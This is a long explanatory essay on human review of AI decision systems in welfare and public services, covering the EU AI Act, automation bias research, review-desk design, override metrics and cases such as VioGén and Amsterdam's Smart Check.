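Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 of the AI Act is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias, in this case automation bias. The article makes developers responsible for enabling reviewers to stay aware of the bias. But the office that employs a reviewer controls much of what leads her to follow a wrong flag, such as her caseload or a savings target.

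### What the developer and the deployer must do

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The developer can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For the benefit office's fraud model, the developer might build a cancel button that also releases the payment, and the office might train its reviewers on the model's known mistakes.

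The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the office's own duties. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if normal use may endanger people's health, safety or rights, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

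Article 26 doesn't mention review time. The "support" it requires could include time, but an office that gives a trained and authorised clerk 72 seconds per file could argue that it meets every listed requirement. Six months is also a short time to keep logs if a claimant can appeal after that.

A developer that follows an official European standard will be presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems was finished, the one on quality management. The standard on human oversight is still a draft, which DIN, the German standards body, published in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It covers matters that Article 14 leaves out, including tests for automation bias and overloaded reviewers.

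### What a duty of awareness leaves unsettled

Laux and Ruschemeier think a sentence in the manual is not enough to meet the "remain aware" requirement. Article 14 says oversight must be effective, so in their view the developer's measures have to reduce the bias. They would also extend this duty to deployers, as part of the "training" and "support" that Article 26 requires. This is a sensible interpretation, but no court can have tested it on a benefits system, since the rules don't apply to those until December 2027.

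It would also be hard to prove that anyone broke the rule. One bad decision rarely shows bias, so an expert would have to look for signs such as files that a reviewer closed within seconds. People may not agree on which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier describe hiring software whose developer treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it falls below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If the software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which is unfair by the developer's test. The employer may disagree, and a court applying discrimination law might use neither standard.

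A developer afraid of fines might also attach caveats to every output. Reviewers would then reject more good advice, and some claimants would lose money as a result. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to machine control, but a mistaken refusal harms a family just as much when a person makes it.

They propose that the standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the duty changes with the evidence. A deployer bound by such a clause today would find useful experiments on some of its choices but very little research on others.

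### Which cases go to a person

Checking every decision an AI system makes can be unpleasant work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the mistakes this system tended to make, or concentrating on borderline marks. The study used four small workshops about people's experiences, so it doesn't show which method catches the most errors.

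It is safer to choose cases for human review by consequence, leaving every refusal and suspension to a person, and to check a random sample of approvals. Many offices would send people only the cases with low confidence scores, which saves time but misses mistakes that score high. Michigan's wage averaging was a calculation based on a wrong assumption, and nothing in the output of such a calculation shows that it may be wrong.

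Case reviewers should pass some problems on to others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from *systemic* oversight, in which someone looks at patterns across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. A reviewer who cancels forty flags with the same cause has helped forty people, but the system will keep wrongly flagging others unless she can report the fault to someone able to fix it.

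### Deciding before seeing the output

If seeing a flag changes how a reviewer reads a file, she could read the file first. Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people who used a simulated AI to help them choose ingredients that would make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

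Reviewers who decide before seeing an AI's advice can apparently become anchored to their own first answer. In *Who Goes First?*, a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who had to record provisional findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people discounted advice that was far from their first judgement, but also one in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's advice despite strong disagreement.

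Deciding first therefore seems to reduce the machine's influence whether the machine is right or wrong. That may be a good trade-off in a fraud office, where wrongly dismissing a flag does less harm than wrongly accepting one. It would be a worse trade-off for software that finds people who are owed a supplement.

A reviewer who receives only flagged claims knows that each one was flagged. To hide the flag, the office would have to mix in unflagged claims that look the same. Reading those takes staff time and intrudes on people nobody suspects, so reviewers should use only what is already in the claim file. The unflagged claims may also reveal problems that the model missed.

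The office also needs a record of the reviewer's first judgement to separate cases in which the flag changed her mind from those in which she already agreed with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first view already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it.

Even when reviewers judge a case before seeing the system's output, their judgement may not stay independent for long. In a 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making the same mistakes after they stopped using it. Similarly, a reviewer who has seen the system flag a thousand people who moved house may become suspicious of movers before she sees the next flag.

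### Warnings, explanations and what the screen shows

The same two psychologists later tested whether a warning helps. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants classified images of tissue for signs of an invented disease. They classified 60 images with recommendations from an AI system that made systematic mistakes, and then 25 alone.

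In the first experiment, with 175 people, some were told that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time, some that it was right 80 percent of the time, and some were told neither. The two statements are equivalent, but people who saw the error rate followed fewer wrong recommendations and picked up less of the AI's bias. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be wrong and biased also reduced the bias people picked up.

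The third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that had no AI. The warning gave some protection, but people with AI still made more errors than those who worked alone. In each of the last two experiments, it made no significant difference whether the AI tended to miss the disease or to report it where it was absent.

Warnings are easy to add, so an office should use them, but it should not expect much from them alone. Vicente and Matute cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song in which any information about accuracy made people less likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether it was worded as "20 percent wrong" or "80 percent right." It is also unclear whether a warning that works over 60 images would still work on a reviewer's five-hundredth file.

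The evidence that explanations help people use AI advice well is weaker than their popularity suggests. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people classified product reviews and answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made them more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct. Vicente and Matute describe the wider research as mixed, and cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

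*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its preregistered experiment varied how detailed the advice was and whether it came with a plain-language explanation. The conditions changed how often people followed the AI but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 percent of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

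That last figure depends on how often the AI was right. If it was right in 80 percent of trials, for example, people rejected 26 percent of its correct answers and 48.5 percent of its wrong ones. In that case, they had some ability to spot its mistakes, but overriding it still did more harm than good.

*First Impressions* (2026) cites two experiments with more hopeful results. In one, showing the model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it. In the other, explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance in predicting diabetes. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?*, an AI system that answers objections in conversation can help people rely on it more appropriately than a fixed explanation does, but it can also increase over-reliance when it is wrong.

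The reviewer needs to see the fact that triggered the flag and a link to its source, whatever else the benefit office puts on the screen. If the fact is a €600 payment, she can use the payroll record to check whether the employer has confused two people with the same name.

### How much time, and what disagreement costs

According to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025), Ben Green, who ran the experiment on pretrial risk scores with Yiling Chen, told the Financial Times that oversight fails because overseers have many cases and a tight schedule. The experimental evidence on time pressure is mixed. The pathologists relied on the AI slightly more when they had only ten seconds, but other experiments have found the opposite. None of these results establishes how many minutes a reviewer needs for each file.

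Giving reviewers more time helps only if they have something useful to do with it. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poor at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring. A reviewer with ten extra minutes will probably do more good by telephoning the claimant than by looking at the same screen for longer.

Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without being penalised. Crick argues that an override gives little assurance if the organisation discourages people from using it. Productivity targets can discourage overrides even when no one gives an order, because accepting a flag is usually quicker than questioning it. What managers measure also matters. In a laboratory experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

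An office should require a written justification and a manager's approval for decisions that hurt the claimant, whether a reviewer or the model suggested them. A reviewer could then cancel a flag quickly, but would need written grounds to stop a payment, whether the model had flagged or cleared the claim. Some offices instead require this extra work for every override. Their motive is understandable, since many overrides are mistakes, but the rule also makes it slower to cancel a mistaken flag.

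Article 14 refers to disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and the draft standard treats these as separate functions. On a natural reading, a reviewer disregards a flag by deciding without it, overrides it by substituting her own finding, and reverses it by undoing what it has already caused. Many systems make reversal difficult. If a flag has stopped a payment and triggered a letter to the landlord, changing "fraud" to "no fraud" on the screen does not restore the payment or correct the letter.

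### When to add a second reviewer

The AI Act requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, although a false match in those areas can do serious harm.

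Adding a second person may help less than expected. In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues also compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss problems the automation did not flag and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unflagged problems.

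Suppose one reviewer misses 40 percent of wrong flags. If a second, equally good reviewer works independently, only 16 percent will get past both (0.4 × 0.4). If the second reviewer just signs whatever the first decided, the pair will still miss 40 percent. If both rely on the same faulty wage record, they will tend to miss the same cases, even if they feel independent. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring and found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

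The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion and look for at least one piece of evidence that the first did not use. This is too expensive to do for every file, but it is worth the money before an office cuts off someone's income or accuses them of fraud.

### Whether oversight can be relied on at all

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security that makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial tools. When something goes wrong, the supplier and the agency can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

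Green would replace this with *institutional* oversight. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify that use and give empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This would expose problems that no reviewer can fix. For example, a clerk can cancel a wrong flag but can't decide whether the office should search bank accounts.

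Gaube and colleagues agree with critics that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control. But they argue that it can reduce harm if an organisation designs it deliberately, with suitable information, trained people and interventions that work. Faas and colleagues describe similar conditions from earlier work by Sterz and others: an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over her own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly.

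There are more proposals for making human review effective than results showing that they work. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and completing it revealed risks that planners might have missed. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the template reduced harm to people.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened calls about possible child neglect saw a computer's risk score, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about the family, which probably helped. The study was observational and covered one fault in one agency, but it is encouraging evidence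 that officials can sometimes catch a machine's mistakes in real work.

The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Green asks for evidence that oversight works, so he could accept a review desk that had it. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight is sometimes not achievable. They disagree mainly about what an agency should do before the evidence exists.

A long trial in working offices would settle much of this. Each office could randomly assign claims to staff without the model, to the model with ordinary review, or to the model with carefully designed review, then count the honest claimants refused and the fraudulent claims missed in each group. If the designed review did better for a year, Green's doubts about people's abilities would look wrong for that kind of work. If the advantage disappeared once reviewers got used to the model, he would be right about everyday office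 use, where it matters most. His claim about blame needs different evidence, such as records of who faced consequences after systems failed and comparisons of whether agencies with oversight rules adopted weaker tools than agencies without them.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers would demand experiments for every high-risk system. But when a system can take away someone's income, precaution is warranted for the human review as well as the model, so Green is right that the review should be tested before the system is used.

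### Reviewing AI agents

All of this assumes that the machine produces an output and a person then decides. An *AI agent* instead carries out a series of actions towards a goal, each depending on the last. Suppose the office uses one to process changes of address. It reads the claimant's letter, updates the record, recalculates the benefit, changes the payment and writes to the landlord.

If processing a claim takes 40 actions and the office handles 300 claims a day, a reviewer who had to approve each action would face 12,000 requests a day. At ten seconds each, they would take more than 33 hours, so she would soon be clicking "approve" without reading them.

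Approving actions one at a time is also a poor way to find mistakes. If the agent misreads the rent at the start, the payment can be wrong even if every later calculation is correct. Small error rates add up too. If an agent gets 99.5 percent of its actions right and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a 40-action claim without a mistake only about 82 percent of the time (0.995 to the power of 40), so nearly one claim in five would contain an error.

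Gaube and colleagues write that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made of several interacting models or agents, and that these systems may need guardrails set before deployment. The draft European standard also provides for cases where real-time human intervention is technically impossible. In such cases, four other measures have to provide more of the protection.

Limits determine what the agent can do. It might be able to read files and draft letters but not stop a payment or change a bank account. A limit in the payment system is much stronger than an instruction to the agent, because the limit still holds if the agent misunderstands the instruction.

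People have more time to notice mistakes when an automated action can be reversed. The office can keep the old version of each record and hold outgoing letters until the next day. A person should approve each action that cannot be undone, such as telling an employer that a claimant is under investigation.

Instead of inspecting every action, a reviewer takes a sample of completed claims and follows each from the original letter to the final payment. If 1 percent of claims contain a serious error, a random sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance. Sampling does not protect against a rare disaster, so the limits have to come first.

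Someone must also have the power to stop the agent, and must know what state stopping it would leave the payments in. If the agent stops after cancelling the old payment but before setting up the new one, the claimant gets nothing. In this case, Article 14's "safe state" would mean that the old payment continues.

These measures come largely from engineering, and there is little evidence yet on how well officials supervise agents in practice. The measures also do not turn an agent's decision into a human one. If an agent refuses a claim within the limits set for it and nobody considers the case, the refusal is an automated decision.

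### A review desk for the benefit office

Suppose the fraud model flags 12,000 of the office's million claims a year. The desk could work like this:

1. Payment continues until a reviewer has decided. A flag alone never stops money or triggers an accusation.
2. The queue contains every flagged claim and one unflagged claim for every three flagged ones. The files look the same when they arrive.
3. The reviewer reads the claim and the claimant's evidence, then records a provisional decision and any questions. Only then does the screen show whether there was a flag.
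4. A flag shows the fact behind it, the source and date of that fact, a link to the record, and how many of the last 100 flags of that type were wrong. It has no colour code and no overall verdict.
5. Any reviewer can cancel a flag with a short reason, and the cancellation reaches every connected system.
6. Refusing a claim or stopping a payment requires written grounds, a chance for the claimant to reply, and a second reviewer who has not seen the first one's decision.
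7. Managers judge reviewers on the accuracy of checked cases. They set no targets for speed, savings or agreement with the model.
8. When three cancelled flags have the same cause, a named official investigates and can switch off that type of flag the same day.
9. Each reviewer spends one day a month on files without any model output, to keep up the skill of deciding alone.
10. The office keeps the logs until every appeal is over, and for at least six months.
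11. An AI agent may collect documents and draft letters. It cannot send an accusation, change a bank account or stop a payment.

Including unflagged claims, the desk handles 16,000 files a year. If each takes 20 minutes, that is about 5,300 hours. Second reviews of 3,000 proposed refusals add another 1,000 hours. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on files for 220 days provides 1,320 hours a year, so the office needs five reviewers, or six to allow for training and illness. The 20-minute figure is a guess until the office times its own staff. If the budget covers only three reviewers, the desk can handle about 7,500 flags a year, and the office should set the model to produce no more than that.

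## Measuring whether human review works

Reviewers can follow all of these rules and still approve most of the model's wrong flags. To find out whether they do, the office has to check the decisions that the model and reviewers produce together against the facts of each claim.

### Testing the person and the machine together

Suppliers usually test a model on its own, and an office might test its reviewers on their own when it trains them. Neither result predicts how well the model and reviewers will do together, because people judge a file differently once they have seen the model's output. Rosbach and colleagues cite an analysis of medical studies in which faulty advice from decision software made a wrong clinical judgement 26 percent more likely, an effect that would not have appeared in tests of the clinicians alone.

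Gaube and colleagues write that oversight might let a person take over when the system fails, catch its errors, or work with it so well that the two do better together than either alone. They judge all three by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. A fraud office needs reviewers who catch errors, but it should also measure the results that staff and the model produce together. If staff refuse more honest people with the model than without it, claimants would be safer if the office stopped using it.

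Before launch, the office can give staff old claims whose true outcome it has established, showing the model's output to some staff but not to others. It also works out what the model would have decided alone. Comparing the three sets of results shows how much reviewers improve on the model's decisions and how much the model's output helps reviewers. The office should repeat the test while the system is in use, since reviewers may grow less careful and a retrained model can make mistakes they have not learned to recognise.

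Establishing the true outcome takes the most work, because someone has to investigate each claim fully without seeing the flag or the reviewer's decision. If the office treats its reviewers' decisions as the truth, even their mistakes will count as correct.

### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Outputs that reviewers changed, divided by outputs they reviewed | It counts good and bad changes alike |
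| Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs that reviewers corrected, divided by all wrong outputs they reviewed | Reviewers who reject everything score 100 percent |
| Right outputs wrongly changed | Right outputs that reviewers changed, divided by all right outputs they reviewed | Reviewers who accept everything score zero |
| Time per case | Time from opening a file to deciding it | A file can be open while nobody reads it |
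| Results by group | Each measure above, calculated separately for groups such as refugees | Figures for small groups vary a lot by chance |
| Success on appeal | Appeals that claimants won, divided by appeals decided | It leaves out everyone who did not appeal |

An office can get the override rate, review times and appeal results from its ordinary records. It can't calculate the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch without knowing which outputs were wrong, which is probably why published figures are mostly override rates.

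The same measures apply when the model clears a claim, which is another reason to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims.

### One million claims

Suppose that 10,000 of the benefit office's million claims are fraudulent. An early version of the model flags 8,000 of them, along with 49,500 honest claims. The total of 57,500 is far more than the 12,000 a year that the review desk was planned for, and only 13.9 percent of the flagged claims are fraudulent. The share is this low, even though the model flags only 5 percent of honest claims, because there are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one.

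The table compares two teams of reviewers. Both mistakenly clear 10 percent of the correct flags, but one clears 30 percent of the incorrect flags and the other clears 90 percent. The office penalises everyone whose flag remains.

| | No review | 30% of wrong flags cleared | 90% of wrong flags cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest people penalised | 49,500 | 34,650 | 4,950 |
| Fraudsters penalised | 8,000 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
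| Honest people as a share of those penalised | 86% | 83% | 41% |
| Override rate | 0% | 27% | 79% |

Even when reviewers override the machine in 27 percent of cases, which might suggest they are independent, 34,650 honest people lose money. With the much better team, four in ten of the people penalised are still honest.

The override rate depends on the model as well as the reviewers:

override rate = (share of flags that are wrong × share of wrong flags cleared) + (share of flags that are right × share of right flags cleared)

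The weaker team's override rate is 0.861 × 0.30 + 0.139 × 0.10, or about 0.27. Reviewers could reach the same rate by overriding all 8,000 correct flags and 7,650 of the wrong ones, which would let every flagged fraudster go and penalise 41,850 honest people.

Reviewers' available time is a useful check on these figures. The six reviewers planned for the desk have 7,920 hours a year in total, or about eight minutes for each of the 57,500 flags if they spend no time on unflagged claims or second reviews. If reading a file takes 20 minutes, nobody should expect them to clear 90 percent of the wrong flags.

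### Planting wrong cases

The office doesn't know which flags in real files are wrong, so it can add test cases to the queue. Staff outside the review desk take closed claims they know to be honest, change the names and dates, attach a wrong flag to each, and mix them with the real files. Reviewers should know that the office does this, but not which files are tests. The software must keep test decisions from reaching the payment system.

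Suppose the office plants 200 wrong flags and the reviewers catch 60, or 30 percent. Another 200 cases would give a slightly different result, so the office should report a range. The usual approximation for a 95 percent interval is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.30 ± 0.064

or about 24 to 36 percent. Applied to the 49,500 wrong flags, this means that the office is penalising somewhere between about 31,500 and 37,800 honest people a year. The range is wide, but even its better end is bad enough to act on.

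The calculation treats the 200 decisions as independent, but six people made them, and one careless reviewer can affect more than 30. The true uncertainty is therefore somewhat larger. The test is also a poor way to rank individual reviewers, because each handled only about 33 cases. A reviewer who caught 10 of 33 has an interval of roughly 15 to 46 percent. Comparing groups takes many cases too. With 100 planted cases about refugees and 100 about other claimants, a gap of less than about 13 percentage points could easily be chance.

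The office also needs to plant correct flags, or reviewers could pass the test by clearing every flagged case. Tests should be rare enough not to make reviewers more alert than usual, and the planted mistakes should resemble the model's real ones. The office can copy errors that appeals or full investigations have exposed, but reviewers will probably do worse on errors that nobody has found yet.

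### Override figures from real systems

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner is to suffer more. In the version introduced in 2019, an officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions, and the software added up the weighted answers to assign one of five risk levels. That level helped determine how much protection the woman received. In 2022, police in Madrid accepted the software's low score for Lobna Hemid, who went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

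Most accounts of VioGén report that officers leave its score unchanged in 95 percent of cases. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, credits this figure to an audit by the organisation Eticas and concludes from it that human oversight has become a formality. But Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) took the figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* also traces it to a 2014 study. The New York Times reported about 95 percent as its own finding, in an article reprinted as The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). If the newspaper relied on the same study, all these accounts rest on a single measurement that is more than a decade old. The 2014 study can't describe VioGén 2, which police have used since October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy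 and Democratic Memory's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The new version has no "no risk" level and requires officers to enter more information.

The 95 percent also includes any case in which an officer thought the score too high but couldn't change it because, as Eticas explains, officers could raise a score but not lower it. The restriction had a purpose, since the initial form was designed to catch as many dangerous cases as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, according to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book on the police risk forms. For this system, the important measure is how many women in danger receive a low score that nobody raises.

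Figures on deaths come closer to that measure, but they also need checking. Sanz Gallardo writes that 55 of 247 murdered women had low or negligible scores, which would be 22 percent. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm linked to AI, also lists 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007, but it lists the 55 with such scores as part of 98 homicides that a review examined. That is 56 percent, which is more plausible because this version accounts for all three numbers.

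The 56 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common low scores were overall. According to Eticas, 87 percent of active cases in 2021 had one of the two lowest scores. The murdered women were less likely to have a low score, so VioGén's scores apparently do reflect danger to some extent, although the system missed more than half of the deaths reviewed. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and police reassess active cases. It also doesn't show whether officers improved on the software, because nobody recorded the officers' own judgement before they saw the score.

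In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile the computer assigned, but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to official figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Its researchers cited lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. These reasons are plausible, but clerks also entered the interview answers that the profile was based on. A clerk who disagreed with a profile could have changed an answer instead, and the records would not have counted that as an override. Poland abandoned the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal found the legal basis inadequate.

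The best-known figure on review time is 1.2 seconds, the average that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly spent on each claim they denied through its PxDx program. The program compared the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents, that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months. Patients then sued, alleging that the doctors had not examined their files. Cigna disputes this account, saying that the program is simple sorting software that speeds up payment, and that nobody goes without care because the checks take place after treatment.

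At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. The average may reflect doctors signing in batches, so it doesn't show how long anyone looked at a given claim. If the figure is right, the doctors had no time to read the files, whether or not each denial was correct. ProPublica also reported that the company expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal. With so few appeals, a low number of successful ones would be weak evidence that the other denials were correct.

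Very short review times are therefore stronger evidence of poor review than a low override rate. Reviewers may rarely override a model because they approve everything, because the model is almost always right, or because the software gives them no way to disagree. A perfect reviewer would override only the wrong outputs, which might be 2 percent of them or, as with the flags in the benefit office example, 86 percent. To judge whether VioGén's 5 percent override rate or Poland's 0.58 percent was too low, an assessor would need to know how often each system was wrong.

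### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a system more thoroughly than most public bodies do before relying on it. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did.

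The model scored each applicant on 15 facts, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Staff could trace a score back to these facts. The city carried out impact assessments on data protection and human rights, and consulted its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte. The system's entry in the public Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes training and written instructions to counter automation bias. When the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

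The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded officials to drop some variables, including age, but still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment should stop because it affected people's fundamental rights. It considered the algorithm disproportionate, given that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

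The city then ran the model on applications from the previous year and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results depended on how the city defined fairness, as these figures for the original model from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
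|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first two rows show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the third seems to show one against Dutch applicants. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, improving one of these measures tends to make another worse, so an office has to choose which to prioritize. Amsterdam chose the first because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. That is a reasonable aim, but the second row shows the risk to applicants who have done nothing wrong. Among them, non-Dutch applicants were about 70 percent more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants, compared with about 30 percent on the city's measure.

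The city tested its caseworkers too, which few public bodies do. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training. Among applicants of non-Western nationality, it gave less weight to cases that had needed investigating and more weight to cases that had not. It did the opposite for applicants of Western nationality. This nearly removed the difference between the two groups on the city's chosen measure, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

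In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to the training data, in which more than half of the cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of applicants. Raising the score needed for a flag could have fixed this problem. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a 22 percent higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women. Chance alone could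 easily produce a gap of 18 people in a sample of that size.

Accounts also differ on whether the city could properly compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the pilot only with older figures.

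Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate, but he wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

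Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks no adjustment could have saved the project. Correcting a bias against migrants might leave one against migrant women, or migrant women in certain districts, and these narrower biases would be harder to detect. He also objects to judging people by what others did in the past, and asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, thought the many protocols had obscured the political question of whether the city should profile applicants at all.

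The defenders' best point, made by Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, is that the city replaced the model by going back to caseworkers whose decisions its own test had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

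The city was right to stop the model. Even if the bias was partly due to chance, the model had failed at its main purpose of investigating fewer people and finding more errors. But this justified stopping only the model. The evidence about the caseworkers also called for action, and the city could have used the same tests to see whether their decisions improved.

### When results should trigger a change

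The limits the director writes down before launch should include numbers. Research can't supply these numbers, because they depend on how much harm to honest people the benefit office is prepared to accept. If the director decides that the office may wrongly penalise no more than 500 people a year, and there are 49,500 wrong flags, reviewers would have to clear 99 percent of them, which is not realistic. The office would first have to cut wrong flags to about 5,000, so that clearing 90 percent would be enough.

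Test results should exceed the required minimum by a margin. If reviewers catch 180 of 200 planted cases, they have caught 90 percent, but their true catch rate could be as low as 86 percent. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is at least 90 percent, the office should require them to catch about 188.

Retraining makes sense when the model has become less accurate but the rest of the process still works. For example, the share of flags that are correct might fall from 14 to 10 percent over a few months because claimants' working patterns have changed. The office should look for the cause before retraining, which won't help if an employer's payroll file has started to arrive with the wrong dates. After retraining, the office has to test the model and reviewers together again, because a correction can seem to work and then fail on new cases, as Amsterdam found when it tried its own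 on new applications.

If reviewers miss mistakes they could have caught from the file, the office should redesign the review. It may need to show them the evidence, give them more time or send them fewer flags. The office should also redesign the review if reviewers correct the model's mistakes less often for one group, as in the earlier example of refugees' claims.

The office should stop using the model if honest people's losses still exceed the limit after one attempt to fix it, or if staff do better without it. It should also stop if it can't measure how many wrong flags its reviewers catch, because it then has no basis for claiming that they protect anyone. While it investigates a serious failure, it should suspend the flags and keep paying claimants. Sometimes it can suspend only some of the flags. In a medical example from Gaube and colleagues, a clinical lead suspends an AI tool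 for the conditions in which it fails and reports the fault to the supplier. A benefit office could switch off flags for undeclared partners and keep those for undeclared wages.

### What to publish

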